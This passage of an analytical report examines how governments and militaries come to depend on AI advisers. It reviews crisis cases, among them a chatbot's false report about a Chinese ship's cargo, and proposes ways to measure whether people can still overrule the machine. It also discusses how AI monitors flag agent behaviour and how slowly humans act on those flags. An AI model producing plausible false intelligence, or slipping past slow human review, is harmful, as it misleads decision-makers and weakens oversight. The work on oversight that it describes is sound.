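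Participants who were unsure of their own abilities often deferred more to the AI. One woman repeatedly revised her work emails with it because she assumed its writing was always better than hers. When ChatGPT got stuck, a confident salesman switched to DeepSeek, a rival chatbot, and got his answer at once. Both his confidence and his access to another chatbot helped.

Another participant had few people left to ask whether the chatbot's advice was any good. She had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She described the chatbot as her adviser and "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She was already isolated when she turned to it, much as a ministry might turn to AI after losing its analysts to budget cuts.

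## Cases in which people followed or overruled a machine in a crisis

Military crises show most directly how people respond when a machine raises an alarm and they have little time to check it. Under the model of dependency capture, some of them will act on the alarm despite real doubts. Judging whether this happened in a given case requires knowing how good the system's record was, who could check it, how much time they had, and who in effect made the decision.

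### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, four people familiar with the episode told CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the four said that armed personnel were getting ready to board.

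The claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked it about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Its answer combined public information with secret intercepts and was wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

Accounts of CNN's story differ on whether the analyst or the AI system put the evidence together. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave the chatbot both the classified and the public material. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the system itself combined public sources with intercepts stored in government databases. The analyst could have compared the answer with the evidence if the Indian Express is right, but may never have seen the evidence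 if Ynet is.

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official quoted by Hindustan Times said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

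The most important unknown is why officials looked at the intelligence again. If the military always re-examines intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, that safeguard should work next time too. But if officials looked again only because one officer happened to find the report odd, the next false report might get through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

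Many outlets have covered the episode, but they repeat CNN, so their agreement adds little evidence, as would agreement among three agencies that share one model. CNN's four sources were all unnamed, and the remark that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An unnamed Defense Department official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and said the department remained committed to rigorous verification.

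Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate with unrestricted access. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter cites public reports, so it doesn't confirm the story either. An inspector general could settle most of the open questions, including who checked what and when.

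### A borrowed track record

If CNN's account is right, the commanders apparently treated the report as accurate because it looked like every other intelligence report, not because an AI had earned their trust. Officials found out about the chatbot only when they examined the report. Human analysts had built up a good record for reports in this format over many years, and the chatbot's claim benefited from that record.

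A calculation shows how this can go wrong even if AI writes only a few of the reports. Suppose one in 200 reports by human analysts contains a serious mistake, compared with one in ten that rely on a chatbot. If a tenth of all reports rely on one, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%,

nearly three times what the commanders expect. With the costs used earlier for routine advice, checking pays when the error rate is above 1.25 percent. Commanders who still believe in a rate of 0.5 percent will leave every report unchecked, although they should now check them all. If they knew which reports relied on a chatbot, they could check only those and cover about 70 percent of the mistakes with a tenth of the work.

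So the military should probably label such reports. The label would have to distinguish a report in which AI identified the cargo from one in which it only corrected the spelling. Otherwise, the label would soon be on every report and be useless. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people in the department had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months.

The officials who stopped the boarding clearly had effective authority, because they could go back to the intelligence, knew enough to see that the chatbot had misread it, and acted in time. It is unclear how much time they had, but cargo ships are slow, and a navy can often follow one for a day while someone rereads the manifest. In this case, therefore, people failed to check the chatbot's claims while they still could, which is an earlier stage of the process than capture.

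Checking AI output may get harder. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, the Indian Express reports. Several of CNN's sources thought that younger analysts trust the tools too readily, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. That is only an impression, and the West Point cadets were young but fairly careful. However, the cadets could see the aircraft they were identifying, and an analyst's age may matter less than never having had to read a manifest without help. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the output.

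CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. Any investigation of them should allow for the fact that false alarms are easier to find than missed threats. If the boarding had gone ahead, sailors would have opened the containers and found the mistake. If a chatbot mistook real weapons components for farm machinery, nobody would board the ship, and the mistake might never come to light.

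### The school in Minab

In February, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

People were probably not following a machine in the Iran school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. The Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab was a fixed site, and former military leaders told Semafor that planners would have selected such a target in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military had missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands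 of targets*. According to the Azerbaijani agency, CNN had reported that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If these accounts are correct, somebody did check the information, but the result either did not reach the people who could have stopped the strike or did not persuade them.

Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The skill had declined for reasons unrelated to AI, before AI could take over the work. A ministry that has lost its analysts in this way will find an AI adviser especially attractive and will be especially bad at checking its advice.

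### Patriot batteries in 2003

The American Patriot system comes closer to the model's prediction. It tracks objects in the air, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed its crew of two. Ten days later another battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

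The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

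The crew had little information to check the symbol against. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The inquiry also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the system would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

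The Patriot's reputation came largely from the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army at first credited it with stopping most of the Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of those engagements. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown little about how well the system could tell a Tornado jet from a missile. Judging that ability by the Scud record resembles the prime minister's reference-class error.

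The crews' trust in the Patriot system also saved lives in 2003. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and counted this as a substantial success. It also noted that the coalition had flown about 41,000 aircraft sorties. A highly automatic system makes sense if missiles arrive in large numbers, but in this war the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

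The reliability of a missile warning depends heavily on the ratio of real missiles to friendly sorties. Suppose the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so only 69 percent of the missiles it displayed would be real. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, more than 99 percent would have been real. A crew trained to expect that many missiles would have trusted the system far too much in a war with only nine.

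John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of the shootdowns at the Army's request and looked back on them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that the designers had automated whatever they could without working out what this left for the operators to do. The operators' job became supervising a machine that rarely required intervention, and the Army prepared them for this difficult work with routine drills. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but neither the software nor the training had adequately addressed this. Hawley thought the resulting trust in the system was unwarranted and uncritical, and he put much of the blame on the organisation that had encouraged it.

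The second shootdown seems to have involved even less of a human decision. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the battery needed to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired at once. On this account, the officer had full authority and gave a valid order without knowing that it would cause the battery to fire.

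Neither crew fits dependency capture exactly. The crew that fired on the Tornado believed the symbol on the screen, so their case doesn't show what people do when they have doubts. The Army had also put them in a position where they never had much ability to judge for themselves, whereas in dependency capture leaders lose that ability over years of good advice. But the result was the same as in the prime minister's office, because they could refuse to fire but had no way to find out whether they should.

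### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion because they believe the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a weaker claim. Aegis tracked the plane accurately, and its recordings show the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft; the crew had to do that, and they misidentified it.

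One operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield, which military planes also used. Others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship while their own displays showed it climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, heard these reports during a gunfight and had less than four minutes from learning of the possible threat to deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The Navy was investigating itself, so its findings call for caution, but it had little to gain from recordings that proved its own crew wrong.

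The crew therefore misread the machine more than they overruled it. Fogarty's report attributed this partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack interpret what they see as one. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The displays also made altitude harder to track. The large screens in front of the captain did not show it, so someone had to read it as a number on a smaller display and notice whether it was going up or down.

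The computer gave Rogers no recommendation to defer to. He needed a quick way to compare what his crew told him with what the system had recorded. The case weakens the argument for preventing capture by putting more people between the leader and the machine. If two officials had summarised the system's output for the prime minister on the night of the freighter, they could have passed on their own fears instead of the data.

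### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

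In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The warning system had recently gone into service, and he did not trust it. Ground radars had detected no missiles, although they could not have done so until some minutes later. Petrov was also an engineer who normally worked on the system and only occasionally stood watch. He believed that the career soldiers who usually did the job might have reported an attack.

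The story depends heavily on Petrov's own memory, since he told it to journalists years afterwards and the Soviet military published no inquiry at the time. Popular versions also exaggerate his power. He couldn't launch anything, and if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But they would have decided within minutes, with his report as their main evidence.

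Whether Petrov's distrust was reasonable depends on how often the system raised false alarms. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and a real attack was certain to trigger the alarm. An alarm would then mean a real attack about 1 percent of the time if the system also gave a false alarm one night in 1,000, but about 91 percent of the time if it gave one only once in a million nights. An officer with the more reliable system would have had good reason to believe the false alarm that Petrov dismissed, and would have been more likely to do so.

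Petrov had other evidence, above all that an attack with only five missiles looked strange. A leader with an AI adviser may not get such a clue. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. A chatbot that draws on what people have written about nuclear war would be unlikely to describe a five-missile attack. The false report about the Chinese ship was similarly believable because it placed nuclear components on a ship in the Middle East during a war that the United States had begun over Iran's nuclear ambitions.

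### Comparing the cases

| Case | System's record | Who could check | Time | Who in effect decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown; commanders trusted the report's format | Officials with access to the intelligence | Unclear, perhaps hours | The officials who stopped the boarding |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Good reputation against missiles; known faults in classification | The crew, with almost no outside information | About a minute | Mostly the system |
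| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Accurate that day | The crew, from their own displays | Under four minutes | The captain, on mistaken human reports |
| Petrov, 1983 | New, and Petrov distrusted it | Petrov; radars could confirm only later | Minutes | Petrov, subject to his superiors |

Time alone does not explain the outcomes. Petrov and Rogers both had a few minutes, but Petrov got it right. He was in a bunker and not under fire, and he knew the system's weaknesses because he had worked on it. The Patriot crew had neither advantage. They also had hardly anyone to ask, so an extra ten minutes would have helped them mainly because the Tornado would have changed course.

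In both the Patriot and the cargo ship cases, the machine's output prompted people to act. If the Patriot's screen had shown a friendly aircraft, the crew would not have fired, and if the chatbot had identified harmless cargo, nobody would have prepared to board the ship. Only in the ship case did people check what the output was based on before it was too late. On the Vincennes, the correct data were already on the screens but did not prevent the shootdown.

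Holding back turned out to be right in all four cases, which makes caution look safer than it is. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov would have delayed the response to a nuclear attack, and if the symbol had been a real missile, a Patriot crew that waited might have died. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which would make it easier for a leader to hold back. But the two men whose treatment is best known had little reason to draw that conclusion from their own experience. The Navy did not punish Rogers for shooting down the airliner, and Petrov said he was reprimanded for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

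### Why the cases cannot give a rate

These cases became famous for their outcomes, so nobody can use them to estimate how often people wrongly follow machines in a crisis. If the public eventually heard about only some of 1,000 military alarms, for example, an estimate based on the ones it heard about could be misleading.

| What people did | Alarms | Chance that the public hears | Known cases |
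|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct machine | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Followed a wrong machine | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Rejected a wrong machine | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Rejected a correct machine | 20 | 50% | 10 |

A historian would find about 37 cases. The machine would be wrong in 70 percent of them and the people in 81 percent, compared with true rates of 8 and 7 percent. The historian would conclude that people followed the machine in 20 of the 26 cases where it was wrong (77 percent), when the true figure is 50 of 80 (63 percent). Correcting for this would require knowing how likely each kind of case is to become public, but militaries keep most of the relevant records secret.

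The Patriot's record gives some idea of which cases are missing. Its nine engagements with ballistic missiles attracted far less attention than its two engagements with friendly aircraft, and most of the 41,000 sorties attracted none.

The people in these cases also differ from the leader in the model. Petrov, Rogers and the Patriot crews were military personnel who worked with sensors and weapons, and their systems reported what was in the air. None of those systems advised a head of government on what a rival state intended or how to respond. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship came closest to receiving such advice, but they didn't know that it came from an AI. No one in these cases had consulted an adviser for years, seen it succeed repeatedly, and let go of the people who could have replaced it.

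If a leader has followed an AI's recommendation in a crisis because she couldn't test it, her case may be hard to recognise. Suppose she orders a strait closed for that reason, and the recommendation happens to be right. The crisis passes, the AI's record improves, and no admiral or inspector general has reason to investigate how she decided.

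## Measurements that would reveal lost decision authority

A government has to find out before a crisis whether its leader could refuse the AI's advice, because nobody is likely to investigate a decision that turned out well. The easiest figure to collect is the leader's override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects, but it can be badly misleading.

### Two leaders who overrule equally often

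Suppose an adviser is wrong in 4 of 100 decisions. Leader A overrules exactly those four. Leader B follows all four and overrules four correct recommendations instead. Both have an override rate of 4 percent, but A makes no mistakes and B makes eight, twice as many as she would have made by approving every recommendation without reading it.

Leaders A and B differ on two other measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations a leader rejects, which is 100 percent for A and zero for B. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound recommendations she rejects, which is zero for A and about 4 percent for B. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell one case from another. Leader B follows advice exactly as often as she should, so her whole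 loss comes from not knowing which advice to follow.

Neither figure shows whether a leader had a view of her own. For that, researchers ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

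RAIR = times she switched to the right answer / all such cases.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong:

RSR = times she kept the right answer / all such cases.

Suppose the prime minister writes down her own choice in 100 decisions and disagrees with the system in 20. The system is right in 17 of these and she is right in three. In one further case they make the same mistake. If she gives way all 20 times, her accuracy rises from 82 to 96 percent and her RAIR is 100 percent, but her RSR is zero because she gave up all three of her correct choices. Accuracy alone would not reveal this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported accuracy and nine reported RSR.

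The 80 decisions in which she and the system agreed don't show whether she relied on it, because she may have followed the advice or reached the same conclusion on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for this reason. Her RSR therefore depends on only three of the 100 decisions, and it would depend on even fewer if the adviser were better.

A low catch rate can also have two different causes, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong advice from sound advice. The criterion is how much evidence a person demands before she rejects anything. If C is the catch rate, F the false-rejection rate, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

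sensitivity = z(C) − z(F), and criterion = −½[z(C) + z(F)].

Here is how an invented office might change:

| | Wrong advice caught | Sound advice rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Third year | 50% | 3% | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Fourth year | 15% | 3% | 0.84 | 1.46 |

By the third year the staff catch fewer errors, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, is unchanged. Their criterion has shifted, which means they have become more reluctant to object. A minister might fix the reluctance in a month by rewarding objections. By the fourth year their sensitivity has fallen too, and she would have to train or hire people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion in people working with AI. Recommendations shifted their criterion without improving their sensitivity, and the usual scores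 for performance and reliance did not show the shift.

### Seeded errors

If an adviser errs 1 percent of the time, a government will encounter about ten errors in 1,000 decisions. At one decision per working day, that takes four years. Officials might recognise only a few of the ten, because unchecked mistakes tend to stay hidden. In a seeded-error exercise, organisers plant the mistakes themselves, which avoids both the long wait and the undercount.

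Airports do this with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to a small share of passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 percent, and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

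It also overstates the screeners' performance, because they found projected items more often than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of projections, and 34 percent showed visible artifacts or an unrealistic scene. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but it was unclear from the data whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the pictures. Seeding also makes threats more common, and people find common targets more easily. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they detect a smaller share of targets when about 2 percent of images contain one than when half do. A government that seeds errors will probably make its staff more alert, which is good for the country but makes the measured catch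 rate too high.

A small team outside a prime minister's staff could test whether her office catches errors by changing a figure in one briefing and removing the decisive cable from another, so that the exercise covers omissions as well as bad recommendations. The team would keep a sealed list of the seeded errors and stop any order that relied on one before it took effect. It should also track how often the office rejects sound briefings, because an office that rejected everything would catch every error. Buser and colleagues could not measure such false alarms with the airport's data.

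Even a few seeded errors can be informative. If the office catches none of ten, its true catch rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26 percent.

In the earlier crisis example, a check was worth the delay only if staff caught at least 25 percent of errors. Eleven misses in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that the office's catch rate was below that level, and six catches out of ten would show that it was above. One to five catches out of ten would be inconclusive. The team would need about 23 seeded errors in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 40 percent.

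Rating individuals takes far more tests than rating a group. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener before real differences between people accounted for 70 percent of the variation in scores, and an average of 481 to reach 90 percent. Planting that many mistakes in a prime minister's papers is impractical, so the exercise has to test her office as a whole.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) propose that AI developers run a similar test on themselves. These companies let AI agents do more and more of their research, while senior staff still approve decisions such as whether to deploy a model. The companies would slip flawed proposals from AI agents into these approvals and count how many the staff override. American clinical laboratories already have to take a comparable test, in which they process samples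 whose contents only the organisers know. Apollo has tested two companies' automated monitors with deliberately planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

### Six other indicators

Seeded errors show whether people can recognise bad advice, but a government would need other measures to find out whether anyone could produce a better plan.

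| Indicator | What it measures | How people could game it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments recorded before advice | Whether the leader has her own view, and when she gives it up | Reading the advice first, or writing something too vague to be wrong | She gives up her view even when she was right |
| Unaided drills | Skill without the system | Rehearsing the scenario or sending only the best staff | Scores fall below the office's own earlier scores |
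| Time between advice and approval | The most checking that could have happened | Leaving the file open on a desk | Approval takes less time than reading the evidence |
| Options from independent sources | Whether she could replace a recommendation | Adding options nobody would choose | All serious options come from one system |
| Staff able to contest the advice | Whether anyone could tell her it is wrong | Giving the job title to people with no time or access | Nobody objects for months, or objectors lose promotions |
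| Exercises with the system switched off | How much the government can do alone | Announcing the date, or picking a quiet week | No workable plan in the time a crisis allows |

Laboratory experiments usually record a person's judgment before showing them the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. This is harder with a chatbot because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, its influence builds up over many exchanges and affects how the user frames the question, so there may be no single moment when the advice arrives. The prime minister would have to write down her view before asking her first question. Her office could also log how often staff open the original cables and how much of the system's draft remains in the order she signs, though staff could manipulate the second figure by changing a few adjectives.

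The time an official takes to approve an assessment is better evidence that she failed to review it than that she reviewed it properly. If she approves 30 pages in 40 seconds, she has not read them, but she may not have read them even if she takes three hours. A delay can also come from overload. Pistillo and colleagues note that staff at Anthropic manually review about 50 AI transcripts a week. At that pace, they would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 warnings from a single incident. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run, whereas the prime minister had one hour.

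A government that counts independent options should treat three ministries that used the same model as one source. It could also track how often leaders choose an option that came from outside the AI system. If they have chosen none in two years, the system may be very good, or the ministries may have stopped trying to develop their own options.

An analyst with formal permission to object may still be unable to do so. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), real oversight requires that the overseer know she may override the system, have trained on cases in which it was wrong, face no career penalty for overriding it, and see its confidence and limits when she has to decide. An analyst whose promotion depends on how many briefings she clears does not meet the third condition.

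Unaided drills and seeded errors can give different results, since an analyst may write a poor assessment without help and still spot errors planted in another. A government should run the first unaided drill before it adopts the system. Otherwise it will have no baseline for comparison, like the researchers who tested airline pilots without knowing how well they had flown years earlier.

A government can measure how much of the work its staff can do without the system by switching it off for a day. The less they can do, the more serious a fault the government must tolerate before it turns the system off for good. The exercise has to cover the ministries as well as the prime minister's office, or officials will telephone a colleague who still has access. Staff could replay an old crisis, such as the Swedish banking crisis of 1992, and try to produce a plan within an hour.

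### Early signs and late ones

People are likely to start by opening fewer cables, approving faster and sending up fewer plans of their own. Later, they catch a smaller share of the AI's errors and score lower when working without it, because they have had too little practice. The last sign is that the government cannot produce a workable alternative in an exercise with the AI switched off.

Early signs produce many false alarms. An office that opens fewer cables, for example, may have sensibly decided that routine checks are no longer worth the time. Late signs are much clearer, but by the time they appear, rebuilding a policy unit may take three years. A reasonable compromise is to use inexpensive measures in response to early signs and expensive ones in response to late signs. If approvals speed up, the government could run a seeded-error exercise that month. If staff catch almost none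 of the errors, the government should start hiring before it learns whether staff would also fail without the system.

Staff may start checking AI advice less carefully before or after a government loses its independent sources. For example, a budget cut can remove every rival analyst at once while the remaining staff check as carefully as before. A government that monitored only staff behavior would miss this loss, so it should count independent sources from the start.

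### Why one threshold will not do

No evidence supports a rule that a leader has lost her authority if she overrides less than a fixed share of recommendations, such as 5 percent. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that clinicians override about 90 percent of alerts from decision-support software, with individual studies ranging from 49 to 96 percent. But those clinicians were mostly dismissing interruptions, which is very different from rejecting a plan for a blockade, and the paper finds no equivalent base rate for work that people delegate to AI agents.

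*Offloading Score* (2026) compared how much people relied on an AI tool with how well they later answered questions about the work, to try to find the point at which reliance becomes excessive. It could propose a threshold for some users, but others relied heavily on the tool and still understood the work, apparently because they were using it to learn. Across all users, the correlation between reliance and understanding was −0.145, so reliance accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

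The threshold would change with the decision, even if it were measured perfectly. The 25 percent in the crisis example assumed a 20 percent chance that the system was wrong. If that chance were 40 percent, staff would need to catch only 12.5 percent of errors to justify a check. If it were 5 percent, checking would be no better than not checking, even if staff caught every error.

People's reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits, so a single measurement in the first months would have been misleading. Officials can also game a target. If a ministry requires them to override 4 percent of recommendations, they can reject one in 25 at random, which would make them about as useful as leader B.

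For now, a government would do better to compare an office with its own past, and look for several indicators worsening together, than to rely on fixed thresholds. Laboratory studies can't yet supply those thresholds because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and most measured one-off interactions.

### What makes people check more

Some of these measurements could also work as remedies. The most obvious is to have leaders decide before they see the advice, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first took no longer and were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. But when they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A prime minister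 who has written down her view may likewise start defending it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. De Jong adds that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. In his own later experiment, participants engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. A leader who lacks the knowledge to handle a crisis might therefore benefit least. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) also warns that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

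Training that exposes people to the aid's failures looks promising. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice. The evidence is unusually direct because the researchers recorded the checking itself, but the experiment was very small. The West Point cadets were also harder to mislead than the public, although it is unclear whether their training was the reason.

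Explanations of AI advice may do little to help people reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people better at accepting good advice (higher RAIR) but worse at resisting bad advice (lower RSR). The estimates were very imprecise, with a range of 0.3 to 32.9 percent for the rise and 1.0 to 24.6 percent for the fall. Explanations with these effects would be a poor fit for a leader who already defers to AI.

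Showing people several answers has had different effects in different experiments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They did much better when the model was right, but not meaningfully better when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on a single AI judgment presented with evidence and reasoning, but seeing two contrasting judgments seemed to reduce this overreliance. The prime minister might therefore benefit from asking for the best case against closing the strait, even from the same system.

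The time a remedy takes depends on how widely a government applies it. If recording a judgment takes five minutes, an official who handles 30 recommendations a day would spend two and a half hours a day on it. Recording judgments for only a leader's ten most serious decisions in a month would take 50 minutes. Nobody knows whether the benefits would last for four years.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

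A campaign to make leaders more independent of AI could cause many more bad decisions than it prevents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people tended to reduce performance.

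The arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose wrongly following advice and wrongly rejecting it do equal harm, and a leader who rejects wrong advice always finds the right answer. If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, overruling helps on balance only when

p × C > (1 − p) × F,

where C and F are again the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. For the adviser that is wrong in 4 of 100 decisions, the catch rate must be more than 24 times the false-rejection rate. A leader who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 8 of the 96 sound recommendations makes ten mistakes, compared with four if she had never overruled anything. In a crisis where the advice has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the catch rate needs to be only four times as high.

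A government should not try to raise the override rate, the share of recommendations that leaders reject. A leader can check a recommendation carefully, find nothing wrong and follow it, and someone with an excellent adviser should do this nearly every time. She needs to be able to recognise the rare case where the advice is wrong and have another plan ready. She and her staff can practise this on past crises and on recommendations with deliberately planted errors, where wrongly rejecting good advice wastes only an afternoon, and still follow the system in a real crisis such as a port strike.
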